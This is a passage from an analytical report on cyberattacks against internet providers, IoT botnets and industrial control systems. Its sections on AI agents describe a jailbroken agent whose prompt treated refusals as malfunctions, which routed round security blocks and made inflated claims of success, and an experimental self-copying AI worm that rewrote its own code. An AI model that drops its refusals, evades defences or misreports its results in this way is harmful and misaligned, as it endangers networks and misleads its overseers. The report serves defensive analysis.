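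The researchers found Chalubo, common malware that criminals had used for years to build botnets, on the affected routers. They concluded with high confidence that somebody had deliberately used it to install destructive firmware (firmware is the basic software a device needs to start). They could not recover the destructive component, establish how the attacker first got in, or link the attack to a known group. No ransom demand or claim of responsibility has since explained the attack.

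Chalubo was active on routers worldwide at the time, but the destruction was confined to one provider and a few router models. The attacker seems to have chosen that limit, which is less reassuring than if a defence had imposed it. Each affected household needed a new router, and nobody has published when the last one was reconnected. Customers with other makes of equipment stayed online throughout because the provider's core was undamaged.

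### False routes and how networks check them

A provider's traffic can go to the wrong place even when all its machines are working properly. On 22 February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube. Two days later, Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing that it was the route to some of YouTube's addresses and discarding the traffic it received. The announcement was meant for use inside Pakistan, but it leaked to PCCW, the Hong Kong company that connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, which passed it on to everyone else.

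The false announcement from Pakistan covered a smaller block of addresses than YouTube's own. Routers choose the most specific route available, so within minutes much of the world's YouTube traffic was going to Pakistan. YouTube began to recover some of it after about 80 minutes by announcing equally small blocks, then smaller ones. The fault ended after a little over two hours, when PCCW withdrew the false routes. This was an accident, but a hostile network could have done the same on purpose, to an internet provider's addresses as easily as to YouTube's.

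The main defence that engineers have built since then is route-origin validation. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce the block and how finely that network may divide it. One of the five regional registries that allocate internet addresses stores the record. Other networks download these records and discard any announcement that conflicts with them. If YouTube had been able to publish a record in 2008 and PCCW had checked it, PCCW would have dropped Pakistan Telecom's announcement and the disruption would have stayed inside Pakistan.

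The defence depends on the holder of the addresses publishing a record and on other networks checking it, even though checking takes effort and mostly protects somebody else. The share of internet routes with a matching record didn't pass half until 2024. Where no record exists, a network normally accepts the announcement.

Validation also checks only the origin of a route, the network at its far end. An attacker can pass the check by forging an announcement that keeps the rightful owner at the end and lists the attacker's network as a step on the way. The forged route is longer than the real one, so fewer networks will choose it, but some will. A newer scheme, ASPA, has each network publish a list of the companies that connect it to the internet, so that others can recognise an implausible path. ASPA is much less widely adopted than the origin records.

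In January 2024 an attacker caused an outage at Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, by misusing the records that networks check to reject false routes. Orange kept its records in an online account at RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East. The account had a very weak password and no second login step. The security company Hudson Rock traced the password to an employee's computer that password-stealing malware had infected in September 2023. On 3 January somebody calling themselves Snow logged in and published records that contradicted some of Orange's own route announcements. Networks that checked the records were designed to reject contradictory routes, so they discarded genuine routes to Orange.

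Orange's customers lost much of their internet access for a few hours, until the company regained the account and corrected the records. Orange said that no customer data was at risk. Networks that didn't validate routes could still reach Orange, which limited the damage. RIPE NCC later made a second login step compulsory.

The attack on Orange España required less of the attacker than any of the others, only one password and knowledge of public technical standards, which any capable model has. It was also among the easiest to undo, because the machines were intact and correcting one set of records restored service. To cause a lasting outage, an agent would have to do the same to many accounts at once or keep the owners locked out.

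### Operation Snowball

The clearest case of an AI agent at work inside a telecoms company is a campaign that the security company Malbear Labs called Operation Snowball. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises Malbear's finding that the agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear discovered the campaign by chance in November 2026, while searching for folders left open to the internet. It found the working directory of the attacker's agent, which held more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports.

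The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, inside software that the attacker had built or adapted. A prompt of about 78,000 characters, the length of a long book chapter, instructed the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals.

The operator, who wrote in Chinese, sent little beyond messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". The operator also chose a range of the provider's network to attack, put three internal machines off-limits and asked about weaknesses the agent had listed. Malbear describes someone who delegated the work and occasionally checked progress. On this account, Snowball served a human's goal, but with much less supervision than Anthropic saw in the 2025 espionage campaign.

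The agent first got in through a flaw in Cisco's telephone software for providers, which Cisco fixed in August. It then used flaws first catalogued in 2020 and 2013 to take control of a machine connected to several internal networks and to gain a second foothold. When security software blocked one attempt to gain more control, the agent tried another way without being told to. When the defences blocked a tool for carrying traffic out of the network, it wrote a replacement. This partly addresses a doubt about AISI's test networks, which had nobody watching them, because here an agent got round some working defences in a real company. But the blocks evidently didn't lead anyone to remove it quickly, so the case provides little evidence of how it would have fared against a team that was responding.

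How much the agent took is less certain, because the evidence varies in quality. The transcripts record the agent's actions and the network's replies. According to Malbear, they show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys, and the directory of users and computers at a healthcare organisation. This evidence is fairly strong, because an agent cannot easily invent a server's reply.

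The agent's reports contain larger claims, including access to subscribers' billing records and to what Malbear calls millions of patient records, in a database that still had its default password. They also list about 80 backups from the system that monitored the provider's business customers. Agents in earlier campaigns claimed successes they hadn't had, and Malbear's post doesn't say whether it checked these claims with any victim. It also doesn't establish which data left the network and which was only gathered for removal, or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations.

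If the monitoring backups are real, they may be the most useful part of the stolen data for a saboteur. A monitoring system typically lists which machines exist, what they do and how to reach them, which an intruder would otherwise have to work out step by step. Billing records are worth money but don't help an attacker stop a network. Malbear thought the evidence was consistent with an operator of Chinese origin but did not link the operator to a state.

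### Thirteen minutes inside a provider

Three weeks later, Microsoft described a much faster intrusion at another, unnamed internet provider. In Maniath and Jasmin (2026), *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, the company connected it to CyberStrikeAI, a platform designed for authorised security testing. The intruders started from a web application the provider had written itself. About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, they were querying subscribers' names, addresses, telephone numbers and equipment identifiers. Within 13 minutes they had planted hidden remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

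Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar", but the way the intruders handled failure stood out. When a login failed, they tried again with a different account or route. When some servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, they routed the traffic through one that could. They copied data, spread to new servers and built that relay at the same time, whereas a person working alone would probably have done these one after another.

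It is unclear how much of this a model did. The evidence for AI use is that the compromised servers communicated with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel. Microsoft says this ties the operation to the platform but doesn't show how each action was performed, or how the operator and the AI divided the work. A skilled person with good scripts could have left some of the same traces. The speed and constant adjustment make heavy use of AI the more likely explanation, but Microsoft does not go as far as calling it an attack by an autonomous agent.

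ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft saw similar behavior in seven more intrusions, whose victims included a telecommunications and payments provider and a national rail operator. Microsoft couldn't tie the intrusions to a single attacker or confirm that CyberStrikeAI was involved. The intruders sought data and access in all seven.

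ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew the tool in late November because attackers were abusing it. By then the operator of the attack on the provider had replaced it with a modified copy of Artex, the tool that Vapor Panda used, which suggests that withdrawing one tool does little while others are available.

According to Microsoft's account, the intruders also wrote their own program for communicating with network equipment and tested it against a simulated reply, which suggests an interest beyond data theft. Such programs can read a device's status, and some can also change its settings. The published details include no use of the program on real equipment, and its purpose could as plausibly have been mapping the network as sabotage. Still, it is the closest either case comes to the equipment that carries customers' traffic.

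### From access to a shutdown

Neither intrusion caused a reported outage. To disrupt service as badly as the Kyivstar attack did, an attacker would first have to get from the servers that hold customer data to the systems that control the core network. In a well-designed network, the two have little direct connection. The attacker would also need rights over many machines at once, and would have to find the backups and the spare systems that take over when the main ones fail. Wiping three web servers would inconvenience the provider, but most customers would not notice.

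Attackers may not need to know much about telephone equipment to disrupt a provider. The hackers who attacked Kyivstar didn't have to understand the specialised software that connects calls, because they could destroy the ordinary computers it ran on. Those computers resemble the ones in any large company, the kind AI agents already handle best.

It is harder to judge how much time AI would save an attacker. Sandworm seems to have needed about six months to get from its first foothold to full control of Kyivstar. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that an AI agent might do this much faster, at least where nobody is watching for it. But nobody outside Sandworm knows how much of those six months the group spent working and how much it spent waiting for orders. The layout of the network may matter more than the speed of the intruder. At Viasat, hackers gained control within hours, without any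 known help from AI, because one badly configured device led almost straight to the controls.

An agent that disables the provider may lose its connection to the model it runs on. This hardly matters for a single act of destruction, because the agent can install a conventional wiper in advance and set it to run at a chosen time. The lost connection would matter if the attacker wanted to keep adapting while engineers tried to rebuild, as Kyivstar's attackers apparently did.

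An attacker must also want to cause an outage, and spies and thieves usually don't. But some states do plan for disruption. In 2024 CISA and its partners warned that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies to prepare for attacks during a future crisis. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether an intruder intends espionage or sabotage. In Snowball, a few short messages set the agent's target and limits. A different message could have set a destructive goal, though the published findings don't show how the model would have responded.

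An outage could also be accidental. Faulty changes by staff and suppliers set off the nationwide failures at Rogers in Canada in 2022 and Optus in Australia in 2023. An agent with control of core routers could make a similar mistake while looking for something to steal. No investigator has reported such a case, but the risk grows as attackers supervise their agents less.

### What the telecoms companies report

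Providers' own security teams ought to be among the first to know if agents are about to overwhelm their companies. For *America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers*, Sabin (2026) interviewed the security chiefs of AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, Lumen and the equipment maker Ericsson in early December. Comcast's Noopur Davis said attempted intrusions had risen since tools such as Artex spread, and T-Mobile's Mark Clancy was seeing more activity from unskilled hackers with powerful AI tools. But Davis and AT&T's Rich Baich had seen no matching rise in successful intrusions, and Clancy said outcomes "really haven't changed". Many of the attacks were crude, and established defences such as stronger logins still stopped them.

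Mikko Karikytö of Ericsson, which makes the specialised equipment in the core of mobile networks, said there were still relatively few reports of autonomous AI attacks on those networks. Most of the intrusions described in 2026 began at web servers and other ordinary software rather than in such equipment.

The companies interviewed have an interest in sounding secure, and they can count only the intrusions they have found. Salt Typhoon spent years inside one network, which shows how incomplete such a count can be. The interviews also leave out small providers, which have fewer staff to watch for intruders. They are still good evidence that the largest American networks have not suffered a wave of destructive attacks, because a company would notice an outage on its own network even if it had missed a spy there.

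The chiefs were more worried about the number of software flaws that AI is uncovering. Davis said these flaws strained Comcast more than actual incidents did. Two years ago T-Mobile had to mobilise teams across the company for an urgent flaw about once a year, and now it does so once or twice a month. Comcast used to search for possible intruders once or twice a day, but on one day in November it did so 13 times.

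Installing security fixes quickly carries its own risk, because any change to a network can go wrong. Telecoms companies traditionally avoid making changes over the holidays for this reason, but T-Mobile is now installing security fixes then too. It uses AI to predict whether an update to network equipment might cause an outage. Tools that stop attacks automatically lag behind the tools that carry them out, and Davis thought reliable ones could be about a year away. Until then, people will have to respond to intrusions like the one Microsoft described, in which the victim lost customer data and three more servers in the first 13 minutes.

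### Keeping the controls apart

The most direct defence against a Kyivstar-style attack is a separate management network. Engineers use dedicated computers to control routers and core systems over connections that carry no customer traffic. An intruder who takes over a public web server, as in Microsoft's case, then has no direct path to the machines that could shut the provider down. If the management network doesn't depend on the main network, engineers can also use it to reach and repair equipment when the main network is down.

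In practice, management networks are rarely completely separate. Staff need to reach them, often from home or at night, and an intruder can use the same route. Hackers entered the management network for Viasat's modems through the device that provided remote access. Intruders can also use stolen credentials, since anyone who logs in as an administrator can control even a separate network. Some management networks also depend on the system they are supposed to help restore. When Rogers' core network failed, its engineers lost their management access too.

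Providers can limit what an intruder could do with that access. They can restrict how many devices one account may change, which would have made the account with access to 100,000 routers much less useful to an intruder. They can require a second person to approve large changes, and send updates to a small batch of modems before the rest. They can also keep backups offline, where no login can reach them. These measures also slow down the provider's own engineers, at a time when they need to make changes faster to keep up with the many newly found flaws.

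## Connected devices and malware that spreads itself

An internet provider can guard its own management network, but it has much less control over the devices its customers connect. Home routers, security cameras, video recorders, television boxes and some shop refrigeration units are small computers with a permanent internet connection, known as the Internet of Things. Anyone who takes over enough of them can flood a provider with traffic, and worms can spread between them.

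### Why cheap devices are easy to infect and slow to repair

Makers of cheap devices compete on price, and security adds a cost that buyers can't see. For years many shipped every unit of a product with the same username and password, which few buyers changed. Brands often sell the same circuit board and software under different names, so one flaw can affect a dozen companies' products. Most of these devices stay on all day, and many accept connections from anywhere on the internet.

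Repair is slow mainly because the people who could do it have little reason to. An infected camera keeps working, and its owner sees no warning and suffers little when it attacks somebody else. Its maker may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a Japanese version of research by the security company Fortinet, describes a botnet active since July 2026 that tries to exploit flaws catalogued as early as 2007. Its operators probably try them because some equipment that old is still online and unrepaired.

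Governments have started to regulate new connected devices. Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer goods since April 2024, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to supply security updates from December 2027. Neither law does much about the devices already in people's homes.

### Worms before AI

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between university and research computers. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure began as a rough guess. The worm contained no destructive instructions, but a design mistake made it harmful. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake the answer, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies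 piled up until the machines were too slow to use. Some administrators disconnected their networks to keep the worm out, which also delayed the emails that explained how to remove it.

Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. The whole worm fitted into one small packet of data, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies, so the main limit was the speed of its connection. David Moore and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

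Slammer had no destructive instructions either, but its traffic clogged networks around the world. In Bellevue, near Seattle, an emergency call centre that served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments lost the use of its dispatch computers, and staff wrote calls down on paper. Slammer picked addresses at random, so the centre was not a deliberate target. Providers contained the worm by blocking the one kind of traffic it used, which was possible because every copy behaved the same way.

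Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, brought this kind of spread to household devices. It tried about 60 common factory logins on cameras, video recorders and routers, so it didn't need a software flaw. An infected device reported each working login to a server, which then installed Mirai on the new victim, so the malware did not strictly copy itself. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling every 75 minutes, and peaked at about 600,000 in November. Switching a device off and on removed the malware, but Mirai could return within minutes if the owner left the password unchanged.

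Mirai's operators used the botnet to flood targets with traffic, which is known as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. In September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second. In October an attack on Dyn, a DNS company, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day, although nobody had attacked those sites' own computers. By then one of Mirai's creators had published its code, and other people were building their own versions.

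One of those versions accidentally caused a large outage at an internet provider. From 27 November 2016, about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's 20 million fixed-line customers had trouble with their internet, telephone or television service. The malware tried to enter routers through a channel meant for remote maintenance. Deutsche Telekom's routers didn't have the flaw it exploited, but the repeated attempts made them fail. The company filtered the traffic and issued an update, and most customers were back online within about two days. The outage affected more households than the 2023 attack that destroyed 600,000 American routers, but Deutsche Telekom's routers still worked after a restart.

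Daniel Kaye, the British man responsible, told a German court that he hadn't meant to cause the outage. He wanted the routers for a botnet, which he was using to attack a Liberian phone company for a rival. Britain's National Crime Agency later said Kaye's traffic had disabled internet access across Liberia. Several network companies that checked at the time saw no nationwide failure, so the damage may have been limited to the phone company he was attacking.

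### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Mirai's successors are much larger. Cloudflare, which protects websites against DDoS attacks, describes one made up of routers, cameras, firewalls and cloud machines in *Aisuru botnet* (2025). It hit telecommunications companies hardest, and Cloudflare estimated its size at one to four million machines. Krebs on Security reported that a related botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, many of them unofficial Android television boxes. In November 2025 the two botnets produced a flood of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the one that hit Krebs on Security in 2016. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it lasted 35 seconds and that Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically.

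Cloudflare has 500 terabits per second of capacity to absorb such attacks, and few internet providers have close to that much. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 0.1 terabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and that more than one terabit per second strains even major internet infrastructure. A short flood can also cause faults that take hours or days to fix.

Attacks from infected devices can disrupt an internet provider even when it is not the target. The network company Netscout reported in October 2025 that outgoing traffic from customers' infected devices had disrupted some broadband providers and caused parts of their routers to fail.

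Police have had some success against these botnets. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, which together had compromised more than three million devices. Court documents summarised by Akamai allege that Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. Seizing the servers stopped the operators from sending commands, but it did not repair the devices.

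The best recent series on botnet size comes from the network-protection company Qrator Labs. Its *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) reports that the largest botnet the company tracked grew from 1.33 million devices in March 2025 to 13.5 million in early 2026. Its *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) put the largest at 2.09 million after the police operation. These figures are actually counts of the internet addresses that Qrator blocked. A home's address can change, so one device may be counted several times, and several devices can share one address. The fall is probably real, but 13.5 million is not a reliable count of machines.

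A smaller botnet doesn't guarantee smaller floods. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. It suggests that the police action may explain the third-quarter drop, but the action came in March, and the number of these attacks rose sixfold in the following quarter. Part of the reason for that rise may be that attackers were relying less on botnets. In the first half of the year they increasingly used reflection, which means sending small requests with a forged return address to public servers, whose much larger replies then go to the victim.

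Qrator expects the largest botnets to grow again, because the number of vulnerable devices is still rising and AI tools make them quicker to find and take over. The rise in vulnerable devices is well supported, but Qrator offers no measurements of the effect of AI tools, and the botnets reached their record size with methods that did not need AI.

Some operators are also making their botnets harder to dismantle. Qrator describes malware called Aeternum that reads its orders from a public blockchain. Because a blockchain is a shared record copied across many computers, police have no central server to seize. Infected devices still have to contact a public gateway to read the blockchain, so a provider could block the gateways, though legitimate users need them too.

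### How fast an infection can spread

A simple equation, borrowed from the study of epidemics, describes this kind of growth. If *i* is the share of vulnerable devices that are already infected, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share grows. β is the number of new victims that each infected device finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable device is still clean. The term (1 − i) accounts for wasted effort: once 90 percent of the devices have the malware, nine out of ten attempts on a vulnerable device reach one that is already infected. The solution is

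i(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − i₀)/i₀) e^(−βt))

where i₀ is the share infected at the start. Early on the infection grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/β. Mirai's doubling time of 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours, corresponds to a β of about 0.55 per hour.

If malware starts on one of a million vulnerable devices, the time it takes to reach half of them is the doubling time multiplied by log₂((1 − i₀)/i₀), where i₀ is the fraction infected at the start. With a doubling time of 1.25 hours, that is 1.25 × log₂(999,999), or about 25 hours. The malware has infected only 1 percent of the devices after 16.6 hours. It takes about eight more hours to reach half and another four to reach 90 percent. Defenders who notice the outbreak at 1 percent have therefore lost two-thirds of the time they had before it reached half.

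Each row below the first changes one assumption.

| Change to the example | Initial doubling time | Time to infect half the devices it can infect | Infected after 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 minutes | 25 hours | About 510,000 |
| 11,000 devices infected at the start | 75 minutes | 8 hours | Nearly all |
| Owners patch half the devices beforehand | 2.5 hours | 47 hours | About 1,000 |
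| The devices have ten different weaknesses, and the worm can use one | 12.5 hours | Nearly 9 days | 4 |
| Each attack takes longer | 24 hours | 20 days | 2 |

A careful attacker can skip most of the slow early stage of malware's spread by scanning for victims beforehand. Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes, after its operators had spent two hours scanning.

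Patching half the devices reduces the early damage by much more than half. A worm that searches at random then finds vulnerable devices half as often, so its doubling time is twice as long, and after 25 hours it has completed 10 doublings instead of 20. Variety helps for the same reason. If a million devices are divided equally among ten unrelated weaknesses, a worm that can use only one of them has fewer possible victims and takes longer to find each one. A worm that could use all ten would spread as fast as if every device had the same weakness. The main reason to worry about AI here is that a model can adapt its attack to each device it finds.

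Repairs during an outbreak add the term −γi to the equation, where γ is the rate at which defenders clean infected devices. The infection dies out only if γ is greater than β. At Mirai's initial speed, defenders would have to clean the average device within 1.8 hours of infection. If they took twice as long and left the passwords unchanged, the infection would level off at half the devices, because cleaned ones would keep getting reinfected. A company with automatic controls might isolate its machines that quickly, but millions of households that don't know their devices are infected will not.

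The equation assumes that every device is equally easy to reach and that the network keeps working, but neither is true in real outbreaks. Slammer's spread followed the curve at first, then slowed as its own traffic congested the links it was using.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that doesn't depend on a fixed list of weaknesses. The researchers gave an AI agent the ability to copy itself and released it on an isolated test network of 33 virtual machines. The machines imitated the servers, workstations and connected devices of an ordinary company, and each had at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers use. The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that the researchers had not retrained. It examined each machine, decided how to attack it, and started a new copy of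 itself there if the attack worked.

The researchers ran the test 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control succeeded. When an attempt failed, the model had usually found the right weakness but written faulty code to exploit it. The worm spread as far as it did because its copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attempts.

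The worm could also exploit flaws that were not in the model's training data. The researchers included three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and supplied the published information about them during the run. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters most to companies that rely on installing fixes before attackers can exploit a flaw. It matters less for a home camera with a ten-year-old flaw, which ordinary malware can already infect.

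The worm took about five days to reach half the network. On the logistic curve, that means it doubled about once a day, as in the last row of the table, while Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. The curve is only a loose guide because the worm's early growth was closer to a straight line. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Faster models and chips will make such worms spread faster, but in 2026 defenders still had days to respond.

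The network was also easy to attack. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or security team. The "connected devices" were virtual machines too, so little can be learned from the test about real cameras, which have unusual processors and stripped-down software. Guan and colleagues didn't try to hide the worm, and it left traces that ordinary monitoring could detect, such as the same stolen logins appearing on machine after machine. An attacker would presumably take more care, but dividing a network into sections that can't freely reach one another would hinder even a stealthy worm.

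The researchers placed their safeguards outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't alter them. These safeguards blocked traffic to the outside world, supplied software downloads from stored copies, and prevented the worm from starting anywhere but the test network. The precaution proved sensible, because the worm changed its own code several times after an attack failed or it failed to copy itself. The researchers also told the Canadian government about the work before publication and withheld details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

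### Where the model can run

The model in that experiment needed a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. A typical home router has less than one gigabyte, and a cheap camera has even less. Even a very small model, with one billion parameters, takes up about half a gigabyte after heavy compression, and running it takes more. A router can send attack traffic or pass along an agent's commands, but the model has to run on another machine.

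If the malware relies on a commercial AI model that runs remotely, the AI company can refuse its requests or close the account, and network owners can block the connection. A thermostat normally has no reason to contact an AI service, so such traffic should stand out. An attacker can disguise it by having every device contact a private relay server, which forwards the requests to the model. Defenders would then have to find and block the relay, as they already do with the servers that control botnets.

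**Someone else's server.** The operators of the model-hijacking agent that the security company Symantec found in 2026 used AI models on other people's servers. The model's owner then pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and has no account for an AI company to ban (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Symantec discovered the agent when the agent tried to use a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators sent the decoy their full instructions, which allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and included tools for stealing data, installing cryptocurrency miners and controlling a botnet.

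The decoy never ran those tools, as Poireault notes, so the instructions are good evidence of what the operators wanted but not that the agent succeeded anywhere. A day later the decoy received a separate request with a hidden script to install mining software. According to Markovic, its author seems to have intended it for camera servers. Mining would slow these servers, but the operators would want to keep them running.

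Attackers have many servers to choose from. Sysdig (2026), another security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Many of them probably run models too small to carry out a break-in, but Sysdig saw an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool in June 2026, so some are capable enough to be useful to attackers. The owner can stop the unauthorized use by requiring a password or taking the server offline, but the attacker can then switch to another server.

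The experimental worm could also install its model on captured machines with GPUs and share it with copies on weaker machines. No AI company can switch off a model running this way. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of failure, since the remaining copies can switch to another GPU. But only five of the 33 machines were meant to have one. If defenders isolated all five, the copies elsewhere would have no model to use.

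The main experiment couldn't test this, because the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated machines. In a separate test, the worm installed a working model on captured GPU machines in about two-thirds of 32 attempts, but the 62 percent figure comes from runs in which it didn't need to do so.

**Malware that carries a small model inside it** would work only on more powerful devices, such as PCs and perhaps some television boxes. Defenders would have no outside connection to cut, so they would have to find and isolate the infected device. The model's size and heavy processor use would help them. The model would also be much weaker than the one in the experiment, which already made frequent mistakes.

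These limits change how an AI-driven worm would grow among household devices. An ordinary worm speeds up because each infected device helps to find more victims. If every attack needs time on a GPU and the newly infected devices have none, the number of GPUs limits how fast the worm spreads. Suppose one GPU could take over one device an hour. A thousand GPUs would then need about six weeks to infect a million devices, and the next million would take just as long.

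An attacker can avoid the bottleneck by using AI only to prepare the attack. An agent on a powerful server could look for a flaw in a popular router and write a small conventional worm to exploit it. The worm would spread as fast as Mirai or faster, and closing the attacker's AI account after its release would not stop it. But every copy would depend on the same flaw, so providers could contain the worm by blocking the traffic it used, as they did with Slammer. They could then prevent reinfection by updating the routers they manage.

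## Malware that damages industrial equipment, from Stuxnet to 2026

A worm is useful to its operator as soon as it runs on a home router, but damaging a pump, turbine or freezer is harder because the attacker has to make the machine do something its designers tried to prevent. Entering the control network is often easier than causing damage, and many controllers accept any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it.

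The intruder then has to know which commands to send. A PLC, the small computer that switches the machinery, holds its readings and targets as numbered values, and an outsider who sees the value 47 can't tell whether it is a temperature, a pressure or a count of bottles. The labels are usually in the engineers' own files. Even with the labels, the intruder needs to know how the plant behaves, which engineers call process knowledge, because closing a valve may burst a pipe or only start a second pump. If the intruder finds a harmful command, a separate safety system may still stop the process before any damage occurs, or an operator may notice and take over by hand.

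Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) covers roughly forty attacks, of which only a handful reached machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two cases from that review, both aimed at Israel. In one, an intruder misused the valves of a food producer's refrigeration system until liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands took little skill, but the attacker had to know that liquid would wreck a compressor.

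The other case was ZionSiphon, malware designed to sabotage water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers finished the part that spreads it on USB sticks. The part meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file, and an error in the malware's check for the right target made it delete itself before it reached that step.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, and its makers are widely believed to be the United States and Israel. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, thin-walled cylinders that spin more than 60,000 times a minute to concentrate the useful form of uranium. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's computer.

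Stuxnet compared each control system it reached with a description of the one at Natanz and attacked only if they matched. It waited, spun the centrifuges too fast for a few minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop. Both changes strained the rotors. An earlier version instead used the valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It also had to defeat the plant's protection system, which Iranian engineers had built to isolate a failing centrifuge before it damaged those nearby. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist, found that this version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop to both the operators and the protection system during the attack.

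Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant around the end of 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought Stuxnet was the likely cause. The plant had spares and kept enriching uranium, so the loss delayed the programme without stopping it. By September 2010 the worm had infected about 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran, but nobody has shown that it damaged machinery at any other site.

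This precision required testing as well as knowledge, and few attackers can build a copy of their target to test on. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm at its own nuclear site, on centrifuges like Iran's.

Help Net Security describes a sabotage program older than Stuxnet, called fast16, which SentinelLabs uncovered. Its core parts date from 2005. It quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations and did not attack machinery. Some of its triggers matched calculations for high explosives and for metal compressed as densely as in a nuclear weapon. Its developers evidently understood weapon design well enough to make the errors hard to spot.

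### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers from Sandworm, the Russian unit that later wiped Kyivstar's systems, took over the control rooms of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across their screens as the hackers opened circuit breakers. The hackers disconnected at least 30 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours.

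The hackers, not malware, opened the breakers, using the companies' own control software. They had got in through malicious email attachments at least six months earlier, stolen logins, and learned how each company's system worked. They used malware to wipe computers and slow the repair. They also ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours, but the companies worked without full remote control for months.

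A year later Sandworm had automated the switching. Its new malware, Industroyer, could issue commands in four protocols that electricity companies use. On 17 December 2016 it opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power equal to about a fifth of the city's demand. Engineers restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour.

The more dangerous part of that attack failed. Substations have protection relays, which disconnect a line when the current rises too high. Industroyer included a tool for disabling them, but a programming mistake in how it addressed the relays made the tool useless. In 2019 Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was only the first stage. He suggested that the attackers expected engineers to reconnect the lines in a hurry while the relays were disabled, and hoped a surge would then wreck equipment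 that takes months to replace. The theory fits the code well, though nobody outside Sandworm can confirm what the attackers intended.

Sandworm's later attacks needed less preparation. In October 2022 the group caused another Ukrainian power cut by misusing a function of a substation's own control software. The security company Mandiant thought the group might have developed that part of the attack in as little as two months. OpenAI released ChatGPT several weeks after the power cut, so industrial attacks were getting quicker to prepare before attackers had chatbots.

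### Triton and the safety system

In 2017 hackers attacked the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant that journalists identified as Petro Rabigh. They had been inside the company's network since about 2014. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

The Triton malware would have let the attackers reprogram the plant's safety controllers so that they no longer shut equipment down in dangerous conditions. The attackers had worked out the manufacturer's proprietary protocol and probably practised on a controller of the same type. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

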